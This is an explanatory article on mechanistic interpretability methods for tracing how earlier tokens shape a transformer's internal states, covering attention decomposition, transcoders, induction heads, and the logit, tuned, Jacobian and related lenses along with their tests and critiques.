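# Circuit lenses for reading context in transformers: how earlier tokens shape a model's internal computation

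## How a transformer carries information from earlier tokens

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Almost every large one, including the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a transformer, a design that keeps a separate internal state for each word or word fragment in the text so far. Each state depends on the earlier words as well as the current one, so the state at "bank" in "they rowed to the bank" differs from the state at "bank" in "she paid the money into the bank". A circuit lens is a method for tracing such a difference back to the earlier words that caused it and the parts of the network that carried their influence. Circuit lenses belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's behaviour by its internal computations.

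Interest in how a transformer carries information from earlier tokens is partly practical. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that behavioural tests cover a finite set of prompts and do not establish which mechanism produced the answers. In a language model, much of any such mechanism involves using context.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

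First, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary of, say, 50,000 entries. Many tokenizers merge a space into the word after it, so a less common name such as "Ralph" is one token mid-sentence but two, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. A lookup table then maps each token to a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding. Each layer changes these vectors, and after the last one, an output matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at each position into a score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

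Most later work describes what happens in between in the terms of Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. A layer reads from it and adds its result back in, and never overwrites it. At any depth, therefore, the state at position t is a plain sum:

state(t) = embedding(t) + everything attention layers have added at t + everything MLP layers have added at t

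Because the sum is exact, a researcher can measure how much each part of the network contributed to a state, and the contributions will add up to the whole. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but space is still limited. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions a hundred to one. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads free up space by reading a piece of information and writing its negative, so something an early layer wrote may be gone by the time a later layer reads the stream. They also preferred the term "residual stream" to the older term "embeddings" because they believed that the vector at one token often reserves part of its space for information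 about other tokens, which is the context a lens is used to find.

A transformer alternates between attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An MLP multiplies the state at each position by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It uses the same weights at every position and has no access to other positions. Attention layers move information between positions. In these models they move it only forward, so position t can read only from itself and earlier positions.

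Without attention layers, a transformer could predict the next token only from the current one. At best, it would learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Any influence of an earlier token on a later state must therefore pass through attention at least once. MLPs cannot move information between positions, but they still matter to context because they process what attention has brought to their position. For example, an attention layer might bring information about rowing to the word "bank", and an MLP there might combine the two into a representation of a riverside.

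### One attention head as a sum over source tokens

An attention layer consists of several heads. They run in parallel, and each adds its own output to the stream. For one head and one destination token t, in notation close to that of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the output is

head(t) = Σ a(t, s) · W_OV x(s), over all source tokens s up to and including t

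Here x(s) is the state at the source position as the head reads it. Training fixes the matrix W_OV, which is the same for every pair of tokens. It determines what the head copies from a source and in what form the copy arrives. The attention weight a(t, s) is a number between 0 and 1, and the weights for one destination add up to 1. Each source token contributes exactly one term to the sum.

A second matrix sets the weights. For each source the head computes a score,

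score(t, s) = x(t)ᵀ W_QK x(s) / √d

where d is the head's internal width, often 64 or 128. The destination's side of this product goes by the name of query, the source's side by the name of key. The product is bilinear, which means linear in either state while the other stays fixed. Double the source state and the score doubles; if the source state is the sum of two parts, the score is the sum of two scores. Softmax then turns the scores for one destination into weights, and here the sources compete. A source can lose weight because some other source scored higher, with no change in its own state at all. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add two qualifications. Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which make the matrix in the middle depend on where the two tokens stand, and some architectures normalise the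 states before the product.

The head's two halves are called the QK circuit and the OV circuit, after W_QK and W_OV. Their separation can cause errors. Elhage and colleagues studied models with a single attention layer, where a head can learn that "keep", followed later by "in", makes "mind" more likely, and that "keep", followed later by "at", makes "bay" more likely. A head that learns both must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because no part of it relates all three words. The QK circuit relates the source "keep" to the destination "in" or "at", and the OV circuit relates "keep" to the outputs "mind" and "bay". Elhage and colleagues found such errors very often in the weights of their small models.

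A large attention weight does not always mean a large contribution to the sum, because the size of the term also depends on W_OV x(s). When a head finds no match, it often attends to a default token, from which it copies almost nothing. The term for source s also measures the contribution of a position rather than of the word there, because from the second layer on, the state at s already contains information that attention moved there from earlier tokens.

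### Freezing the attention weights

The head's output is not a linear function of the states, because the source state x(s) enters twice, once in W_OV x(s) and once inside the softmax that sets the weights. Doubling x(s) does not simply double its term, and may also change the other tokens' terms.

Elhage and colleagues avoid this problem with a thought experiment. They run the model once and record every attention weight, then run it again using the recorded weights instead of computing new ones. In the second run, each head multiplies each source state by a fixed matrix and a fixed number and adds up the results, so its output is linear in the source states. Doubling x(s), for example, doubles its term and leaves the others unchanged. In an attention-only model, ignoring normalisation, the whole path from tokens to logits becomes linear, so each logit is an exact sum of contributions from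 the input tokens.

Full transformers present two further obstacles. The first is a normalisation step that rescales the stream before a layer reads it. The scaling factor depends on the state, so researchers usually freeze it too. The second is the MLPs, which are harder to handle and need to be replaced with a substitute.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes freezing the attention weights as splitting the problem into explaining the behaviour given where the heads attended, and explaining why they attended there. A calculation with frozen weights addresses only the first part, and only for the prompt that supplied the weights. If someone edits a state so heavily that the real model would attend elsewhere or normalise differently, the frozen version no longer describes what the model computes.

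### Features, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Knowing that a source token contributed a certain vector is of little use unless we can interpret that vector. Its individual entries seldom help, and neither do the neurons inside MLPs, because a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that are each active on few inputs and often match one describable concept.

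Researchers use the word "feature" in different ways. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as a property of the input that a person can interpret and that the activations encode, such as "animal" or "pet" for the token "dog". Barez and colleagues also require that changing the feature should change the related behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues use the word for the units of the dictionary they have trained, only some of which have a clear meaning.

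The usual explanation for why single neurons respond to several things is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. This is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues point to work in which neurons came to respond to several things even though there were enough neurons for each thing to have its own. They also treat the idea that concepts correspond to linear directions as an approximation with known exceptions.

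A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool for finding features. It converts a state into a much longer list of activations, most of them zero, and rebuilds the state as a weighted sum of learned directions. Training minimizes both the error in the rebuilt state and the total amount of activation, so the autoencoder represents each state with a few directions out of many thousands. A researcher then reads the texts on which a feature is most active and tries to name it. The learned directions may not be the ones the network itself computes with. Different dictionaries, or sets of learned directions, can rebuild the same states about equally well, so Barez and colleagues advise treating any one of them as an approximate decomposition among several.

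An SAE describes a state at one place, but not how an MLP turns one state into another. To describe that step, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE but is trained to approximate the MLP's output from the MLP's input. Each feature i has an encoder vector eᵢ and a decoder vector dᵢ.

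activation zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bias), output = Σ zᵢ dᵢ + bias

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A feature is active to the extent that the incoming state points along its encoder vector, and its decoder vector determines what it adds to the output. With SAEs on either side of an MLP, the link between an early feature and a late one runs through the whole nonlinear layer and changes from input to input. With transcoders, the direct contribution of feature i to a later feature j at the same token is zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ), where zᵢ is feature i's activation, dᵢ is its decoder vector, and eⱼ is feature j's encoder vector. Only the activation depends on the prompt, so the dot product can be computed from the weights without running text through the model.

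The same step works across positions. Take the head's sum over sources, and measure each term along the encoder vector of a later feature j:

contribution of source s to feature j at t = a(t, s) × (eⱼ · W_OV x(s))

This is one number for each pair of attention head and source token. The CircuitLens method in *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses these numbers to identify the context that activates a feature. Attribution graphs chain comparable steps through many layers.

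Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE in the same layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, and judged them without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. This is enough to conclude that transcoder features are at most slightly less readable than SAE features, but not enough to rank the two. Accuracy is a greater concern than readability, because a transcoder stands in for the MLP, and a calculation on it describes the model only to the extent that the transcoder matches the MLP.

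### Induction on a repeated name

A circuit is a set of connected model parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. The parts may be whole components, such as attention heads, or single features. The best-known example needs only two heads, and Rai and colleagues illustrate it with the text "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D". The tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", so after the second "D" the model should predict "urs".

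The model does this in two steps. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. At the first "urs", it writes roughly "the token before this one was D". In a later layer, an induction head at the second "D" forms a query from the current token that matches keys labeled "preceded by D". The head therefore attends to the first "urs", and its OV circuit copies "urs" into the prediction. Once the model has produced "urs", the same two steps lead to "ley".

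The previous-token head must sit in an earlier layer than the induction head, because the label at "urs" has to exist before the induction head computes its scores. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the earlier head alters the keys of the later one. They found it in a two-layer model without MLPs and tested it on sequences of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right places, even though ordinary statistics about which token follows which don't help on such input.

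*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses that test to define an induction head as any head that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and makes the model more likely to predict it. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and removed heads more than 50,000 times. In small models, the removals gave causal evidence that induction heads account for much of the models' ability to learn from context. For large models, the evidence that they account for most of it was mainly correlational. Kamath and colleagues have since traced a case of induction in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, and found a previous-token step there as well.

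Two earlier tokens were responsible for the prediction. The induction head copied "urs", but it attended to "urs" only because the first "D" came just before it. A calculation with frozen attention weights attributes the prediction to "urs" and almost none of it to the first "D", because hardly any of what "D" contributed passes through the induction head's OV circuit. Elhage and colleagues held the attention weights of their two-layer model fixed and removed every path on which one head copies what another head has copied. The model's predictions became only slightly worse, which suggests that its first-layer heads help its second-layer heads almost entirely by influencing where they attend.

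### Attribution and intervention

If we replace the first "D" with another letter and rerun the model, this circuit no longer favours "urs". So the first "D" mattered, even though the frozen calculation gave it almost no credit. The results differ because they come from different kinds of procedure, and neither is a mistake.

Attribution divides a quantity, such as a logit or a feature's activation, among its inputs. The head's sum over source tokens is an attribution, and so is the product zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ). Another common method multiplies a token's embedding by the gradient of the output, which is the rate at which the output responds to small changes in that embedding. Attribution takes little compute, since one run of the model can yield a number for every token. But a quantity can be divided in many ways, and Barez and colleagues note that different methods can give substantially different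 explanations of the same prediction.

Researchers intervene on a model by changing an internal state or the input and rerunning the model. Rai and colleagues describe the standard form with two prompts, "The capital city of France is" and "The capital city of Italy is". Researchers run both prompts and store the activations, then rerun the France prompt with one component's activation replaced by its activation from the Italy run. If the model no longer outputs "Paris", that component's original contribution was necessary for this prompt. The reverse experiment puts one activation from the France run into the Italy run. If the model then outputs "Paris", the component is to some degree sufficient to restore that answer.

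Interventions can also mislead. Setting an activation to zero or adding noise may put the network in a state that never occurred in training, so its failure is weak evidence about what the component does. Using an average over many prompts is safer, but if the normal values lie on a circle, their average falls inside it, where there are no normal values. Swapping in a value from another real prompt avoids this problem. The rest of the network may also compensate for an edit, so a small effect doesn't show that the component was unimportant. Kamath and colleagues suspect this happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where heads in later layers seemed to start attending to a token once earlier heads had stopped.

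Attribution and removal can disagree about how much each token contributes. Suppose a feature becomes active only when its input exceeds 5, and two earlier tokens contribute 4 each. Attribution gives each token half the credit. But removing either token lowers the input to 4 and makes the feature inactive, so the removal test gives each token full credit.

Researchers tend to use attribution to find candidates and intervention to check them. For example, Ameisen and colleagues pushed the model's states along the features their attributions had singled out, and found that the effects generally agreed qualitatively with the attributions, with some deviations. Both methods help show which earlier tokens shaped the state at a given position, how their influence got there, and whether it affected what the model went on to produce.

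## Decoding a hidden state into words

A lens turns the hidden state at a token into a ranking of the vocabulary. For a state halfway through the network, the top entries might be "spider", "spiders" and "web". A concept is readable in a state under a given lens if a word for it ranks near the top, for example among the first ten tokens.

Readability therefore depends on the lens as well as on the state, and it differs from what a probe measures. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled states to detect one kind of information. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) measured both in Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba. The prompts contained passages in various languages without naming the language. In one task, the model had to look up the passage's language in a table and answer with the matching symbol. In a control task with the same answer format, the language was irrelevant.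 A single linear probe identified the language in every task, with 58% accuracy in the control and 81% when the prompt asked for the language outright, against 9% for probes with shuffled labels. Under the Jacobian lens, the language's name ranked higher when the task required it, which suggests that the information was present in every task but more readable in those that required it.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

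The oldest of these methods, the logit lens, needs no training. A pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, published it in 2020. It takes the state h at layer ℓ and applies the model's own last steps, the final normalisation and the unembedding W_U:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

Applying the unembedding directly to a hidden state gives the prediction the model would make if every later layer added nothing. This shortcut is plausible because layers only add to the residual stream, so the state at layer 20 is already part of the final sum. But it assumes that all layers share one coordinate system, so that the direction that represents "spider" at layer 20 is the same direction that raises the logit of "spider" at the end.

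*J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face explainer, applies the logit lens to Gemma-3-4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The lower layers shown give possible continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. *MicroLens* (2026) recounts that researchers have used such readouts to argue that multilingual models pass through English on the way to other languages.

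On some models the shared-coordinates assumption breaks down. In 2023 Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens favours certain tokens, is unreliable in early layers, and fails entirely on models such as BLOOM and OPT, according to the summary in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026). Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds a learned correction for each layer, consisting of a matrix A_ℓ and a bias b_ℓ:

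tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ until the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This makes the tuned lens good at predicting the output from an early layer, but the training objective does not reward showing an intermediate step when the readout could show the likely answer instead.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published a lens based on a state's effects rather than on a forecast, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A change to the state at layer ℓ and position t passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final state at t and, through attention, at later positions t'. If the change is small enough, the shift is proportional to it, and a matrix called the Jacobian, written ∂h_final,t' / ∂h_ℓ,t, describes the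 proportion. Its entry in row i and column j is how much number i of the final state changes per unit change in number j of the earlier one.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the mean of these matrices:

J_ℓ = mean of ∂h_final,t' / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, source positions t, and all target positions t' ≥ t

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Gurnee and colleagues computed the mean over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text that resembles a model's training data. This gives each layer one square matrix, J_ℓ, which is used for every prompt. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is one token's J-lens vector, a direction in the residual stream, and the token scores highly when the state points along it.

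In practice, the calculation sums the effects on all target positions instead of averaging them, as *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) describes in extending the lens to Mamba models, which are recurrent. For prompts of equal length, this changes only the overall scale of J_ℓ, and the normalisation removes that scale.

The Jacobian is averaged over prompts because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a general tendency to put a concept into words with the particular use the model is making of the concept in that text. Suppose a state contains "spider". In a question about legs, slightly more "spider" makes "8" more likely. In a fairy tale it might favour "web", and in an article about phobias, "fear". These effects differ from text to text, so averaging over a thousand prompts dilutes them. But more "spider" also makes the word "spider" more likely in many texts where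 the animal might come up later, so this effect remains in the average.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian et al., 2026) makes the argument precise. It splits each Jacobian into a part shared by all contexts and a part specific to its context. If the same small change is made in many contexts and the context-specific responses are averaged, the squared length of that average equals the expected dot product between the responses in two randomly drawn contexts. When those responses point in unrelated directions, the dot product is close to zero and the context-specific part nearly vanishes from the lens.

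On the Gemma prompt about webs, "Spiders" appears in the J-lens readout at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, before any form of the word appears in the logit lens. From layer 25, the J-lens readout shifts to body parts, with "legs" and "claws". In larger models, the J-lens is useful across a wide range of layers, but not all of them. Barez and colleagues put this range at roughly 38% to 92% of the depth of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readouts from earlier layers are mostly noise, and those from the last few layers show only the next token.

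### Why an average Jacobian is not a regression

Fitting a regression from early states to final ones also gives a linear map, but this map can differ from the average Jacobian because it reflects which final states tend to accompany an early state, rather than how a small change in the early state would affect the final one.

A small example shows how much a regression slope and an average derivative can differ. Suppose a later MLP writes "eight" only when the amount of "spider" in the state exceeds 5, and then writes an amount equal to the excess. In nine texts out of ten there is no "spider", and in the tenth the amount is 10, so the MLP writes 0 or 5. Regressing "eight" on "spider" gives a slope of 0.5. The derivative is 0 in nine texts and 1 in the tenth, so its average is 0.1. The regression gives "eight" five times as much weight because it includes everything the model later computes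 from "spider". A lens fitted by regression is therefore liable to show the answer instead of the concept that led to it.

In one special case the two coincide. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, apply a known result, Stein's lemma, to show that if the states h follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and the final state is a function f of h, then

mean Jacobian of f = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

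The right-hand side is the slope of the least-squares regression, so Yan and colleagues interpret the J-lens as an approximation to the best linear readout. They attribute its failure in early layers to errors from the curvature of f and from the states' departure from a Gaussian, both of which grow with the distance to the top. Ostrow and colleagues object that this departure is large, since a few activations in a transformer are orders of magnitude bigger than the rest.

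Regression on h has a further problem, which would remain even if the states were better behaved. The final state also depends on other positions, whose contents vary together with h, so the regression attributes their contributions to h. A Jacobian holds those positions fixed, which is better for finding out what one state contains.

### How the three lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six kinds of prompt in which the model has to form a known intermediate concept that neither appears in the text nor is the next word. The prompts involved multi-step facts, questions in other languages, arithmetic, rhyming couplets, misspelt words, and short passages that evoke an unnamed idea. A lens was counted as recovering a concept if the concept's token was among its top k tokens at any layer, and the score combined the results for many values of k. The J-lens did best on all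 six kinds of prompt. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step facts and evoked ideas, and substantial on the other four.

The tuned lens came last, recovering almost nothing on evoked ideas and rhymes, where the next token was only a full stop or a line break. To answer one prompt with "red", the model must first identify Mars. The J-lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red" as the layers go up. The logit lens gives "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only fragments such as "vah" below 58% of the depth. The tuned lens gives "red" from 38% onwards. In the first third of the network, its learned matrix barely alters the state, and its advantage in prediction comes almost entirely from the bias, which is the same for every input and so doesn't depend on the state being read.

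These tests favor the J-lens, since its designers chose prompts containing the kind of content it was built to find. Gurnee and colleagues also compared causal effects, a test less open to this objection. For each lens, they removed from the hidden state the direction it assigns to the intermediate concept and measured how much the model's output changed. On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction from either of the other lenses. They acknowledge that the logit lens remains useful.

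It is less clear how much of this advantage comes from including future positions. Gurnee and colleagues describe a self-only version of the lens, which keeps only the effect on the present position, and a future-only version, which keeps only the effects on later ones. They report that the variants they tested perform fairly similarly. But an outside researcher whom Anthropic asked for a public review concluded from the same appendix that versions restricted to a single position beat the logit lens only mildly, and that effects on future tokens therefore account for most of the advantage.

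Yan and colleagues ran a comparable test on Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model. They counted the combinations of layer and position at which an intermediate concept ranked in the top ten.

| Version of the J-lens | Average of six tasks | Multi-step facts | Misspelt words |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positions | 18.7 | 16.6 | 14.4 |
| Same position only | 17.1 | 13.3 | 16.1 |
| Later positions only | 15.0 | 16.8 | 10.8 |

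For multi-step facts, the version using only effects on later positions matched the full lens, while the same-position version found somewhat fewer concepts. For misspelt words, the same-position version did best, and including later positions lowered the count. These results fit the tasks, because a word's correct spelling matters mainly at the word's own position, while a fact may be needed several words later. The experiment did not include the logit lens, so it cannot settle the dispute over the gap, but it is evidence against a single answer for all kinds of content.

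Another variant computes the Jacobians with frozen attention weights. Gurnee and colleagues found that this could increase the causal effect of the resulting directions. Whether the J-lens can read a state therefore does not seem to depend on the state's ability to change the attention weights.

### Swapping one concept for another

A word in a ranking shows that the state resembles other states that lead to that word. To find out whether the model relies on the concept in this prompt, researchers have to change it. Gurnee and colleagues do so by swapping. They take the J-lens vectors of two tokens, such as "spider" and "ant", measure how much of each the state contains, and exchange the two amounts:

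c = V⁺h, h_new = h + V(swap(c) − c)

The columns of V are the two vectors, and its pseudoinverse, V⁺, gives the two coefficients c. Anything outside the plane of the two vectors is unchanged.

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. After the swap from "spider" to "ant" at every position, it answers 6, though neither word occurs in the prompt. In a test of 50 such two-step questions, with the replacement chosen at random from the same category, the answer that fit the replacement ranked first after the swap in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

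Swapping the "spider" vector appears to change the answer through the intermediate concept, rather than directly through some "8" contained in the vector. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by also swapping the answers themselves and comparing the layers at which each swap worked. If the concept swap changed the answer directly, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth, but the concept swap took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier in the network.

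The second experiment tested whether the same swap could change the answers to several different questions. In prompts about the capital, language and continent of France, swapping the vector for "France" with the one for "China" produced China's capital, language and continent. Across countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Failures were concentrated where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens, and number words did worst. Either the model handles small numbers by other means, or the vectors for number tokens do not match the directions it uses for them. The swap cannot distinguish these possibilities, so a failed swap is weak evidence that a concept played no part.

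*MicroLens* combines reading and editing in one viewer, which displays the residual stream as a grid of layers and positions. The paper applies the viewer to a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas.

### A failed replication on GPT-2

In an independent test on GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, the logit lens did better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Both models date from 2019 and have 124 million and 355 million parameters, respectively. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top choice for the next token, over 60 prompts. In the early layers of the small model, the J-lens typically ranked that token thousands of positions down, while the logit lens kept it within about the first 43. Fitting the J-lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference.

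Gurnee and colleagues report the same thing for Sonnet 4.5, so this result does not contradict the original claim. Of the three lenses, theirs agreed least with the model's next-token prediction, which they call "a feature rather than a defect". A lens that reads "spider" from the state at "webs" has found the unspoken concept, but it scores badly on next-token agreement if the next word is "is". Rank measures of this kind also reward a lens for listing common tokens. In GPT-2, both lenses add a constant term to every readout, and this term correlates at 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency.

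The J-lens also did worse in the GPT-2 test on a second measure, which used the tokens one to five places ahead. It did worse at every distance, and this result is harder to dismiss because the J-lens's definition includes effects on later positions. Still, the words that follow in a text are mostly not concepts the model is reasoning with, and an average effect over many contexts does not predict what will follow in a particular one. A direct test would use questions that GPT-2 can answer only through an unstated intermediate step and check whether that step appears in the readout, though models this small may answer few such questions.

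The J-lens has worked better on larger models. The outside reviewer's group reproduced several of the original findings on Qwen3.6-27B with a lens fitted on only 25 prompts. The evidence for the lens therefore comes from models with billions of parameters, and its value for models the size of GPT-2 is unproven.

### Noise, false positives and the early layers

The public review was favourable overall, and the swaps impressed the reviewer most. But the reviewer expected the lens to miss concepts, produce false positives, and be noisy even for concepts it can reach. The reviewer reasoned that averaging Jacobians over ordinary text is a crude way to find the directions a model uses. Interventions should be less reliable than readings, because removing an imprecise direction removes only part of the concept and also disturbs other things. On this view, the lens is good for suggesting what a model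 might be doing, but much less good for confirming it.

A preregistered test on Qwen2.5-7B supports part of that prediction. The task was to detect when the model was silently following a hint. The J-lens scored 0.746 and a baseline that used only the words in the text scored 0.690, a gap smaller than the preregistered margin. The lens scored close to chance on control inputs with nothing to find, so false positives were not the problem there.

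Noise is clearest in early layers, where the lens could be failing or the content could be missing. A variant called the R-lens suggests that the noise comes partly from the lens. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of lenses for eight models, describes the R-lens as the same estimator with a modified backward pass, the step that computes the Jacobians. The modification treats each normalisation factor as a constant, treats the nonlinear part of each MLP as a fixed multiplier, and divides the credit evenly where an MLP multiplies two signals together, but leaves attention unchanged. It is meant to stop errors from building up over dozens of layers.

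On the prompt "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the R-lens shows "basketball" at the token "Jordan" by layer 4, while the J-lens shows it only at layer 20. On a question about the country where sushi originated, the R-lens shows "Japan" at the token "sushi" at layer 2, and the J-lens at layer 14. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models tested, but its advantage grew with model size. On most models, removing the R-lens directions also reduced accuracy on two-step questions more than removing the J-lens directions did.

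"Basketball" at "Jordan" is better evidence of context than "Japan" at "sushi". "Japan" could come from the word "sushi" alone, as a fixed association. But "Jordan" could also be a country or a river, so a state that favours the sport most likely already contains information from "Michael".

### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens has vectors only for single tokens in the vocabulary, and many concepts take several tokens to express, so the vocabulary limits what a reader can find. Qwen's vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases as single tokens, and the reviewer's group noticed tokens meaning "what does it mean" on ambiguous sentences. For instance, they appeared at the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line,", shortly before "song" or "poem". The lens could not have shown this phrase with an English vocabulary, which has no single token for it.

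Gurnee and colleagues proposed two extensions. One builds vectors for a fixed list of phrases, and the other trains additional models to put a state into words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces Concept Lens, a method that needs less compute. In one example, a prompt asks what to call the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the intermediate step is "black hole". At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth, but that word could equally be the start of "black coffee".

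Concept Lens first gives the model the original prompt and a high-ranking token, such as "black", and has it complete the phrase in several ways. It then inserts each candidate phrase into a fixed, unrelated text that includes an instruction to keep the concept in mind. Subtracting the usual values from the model's states at later words of that text gives a vector for the whole phrase. Finally, the method ranks the candidates alongside ordinary tokens by how well their vectors match the original state under the lens.

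On 2,400 fill-in questions for each of five models, the right phrase reached the top ten in 36.6% of cases with the J-lens, 54.5% with the R-lens and 21.7% with the fixed-list method. When Gong and colleagues added the right phrase to the candidates by hand, it reached the top ten in 80% to 99% of cases, so the weak point is the search for candidates.

That search could also introduce errors. The model has the whole prompt as input when it completes "black", and given the prompt and the correct first token, it produces the full concept about 90% of the time. A plausible candidate may therefore come from the prompt rather than the hidden state. Only the second stage ties the candidate to the state, so the evidence about the state comes from the scoring and from the swaps that Gong and colleagues carried out with the phrase vectors.

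### Which directions the average favours

An average of many matrices need not resemble any one of them, so it is worth asking what kind of content survives. Ostrow and colleagues show that the strength with which the lens responds to a direction v is a product of three factors:

‖J_ℓ v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The first factor, a(v), is the average size of the effect that a small change along v has on the final states. The second, ρ_τ, ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the effects on different later positions agree. A document's topic has a high ρ_τ because it influences every later word in much the same way, while a word's grammatical type has a low one. The third, ρ_c, likewise measures agreement across contexts. It would be low for content that the model treats differently after an instruction such as "today is opposite day".

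They confirmed the pattern in four open models, where the leading J-lens directions scored higher on all three factors than random directions. They also trained small transformers to track three hidden variables that persisted for different lengths of time, and the lens ranked the variables in the order the theory predicted. None of the three factors depends on how much the states vary along a direction. This helps explain why sparse combinations of J-lens vectors never account for more than 10% of the variance in the states, a finding by Gurnee and colleagues that might otherwise seem to count against the lens.

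The third factor is a bias when the lens is used to read context, because the lens favours content that has the same effect whatever came before and suppresses content that matters only in combination with particular earlier words. Researchers have begun to adjust for this. Ostrow and colleagues describe a family of lenses that pick out faster-changing content. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a J++-lens, which sorts the states at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each cluster, and combines the eight averages with learned or chosen weights.

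The average is also uneven across positions. Yan and colleagues measured the size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions and found that a small share of pairs accounts for most of the total. Some of these pairs join a position to itself, and others involve a few special positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones. Building the lens from only the largest 20% of pairs raised the average number of intermediate concepts found on Qwen3-8B from 18.7 to 22.1.

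Yan and colleagues also report that Jacobians shrink towards the top of the network, but Mazaheri gives a reason to distrust comparisons of Jacobian size between layers. Multiplying the residual stream at a layer by any positive number, and adjusting the weights around it to compensate, changes the size of the Jacobians but not the function the model computes. This objection does not apply to comparisons within one layer, or to the readouts, where the final normalisation cancels the factor.

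### The earlier tokens behind a readout

Every lens described here takes one vector and returns words. J_ℓ relates a state to what the model may output afterwards, and the readout does not refer to the positions before t. If two prompts produced the same vector at the same layer through different computations, the lens would return the same words for both.

Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a crooked painting. At a fragment of the word "crookedly", the top J-lens token was "orange" across a range of layers. The conclusion that "orange" came from the instruction is based on comparing prompts. In tests of this kind, the target concept almost never appeared without the instruction.

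Researchers can also decode the difference between two hidden states. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) took pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they raised a certain kind of doubt, which neither prompt named, and subtracted one state from the other. Under the J-lens, the difference for ambiguity read as "ambiguous", and the difference for conflicting evidence read as "controversial". This method shows what a change in the text contributed, but only for changes the researcher thought to make.

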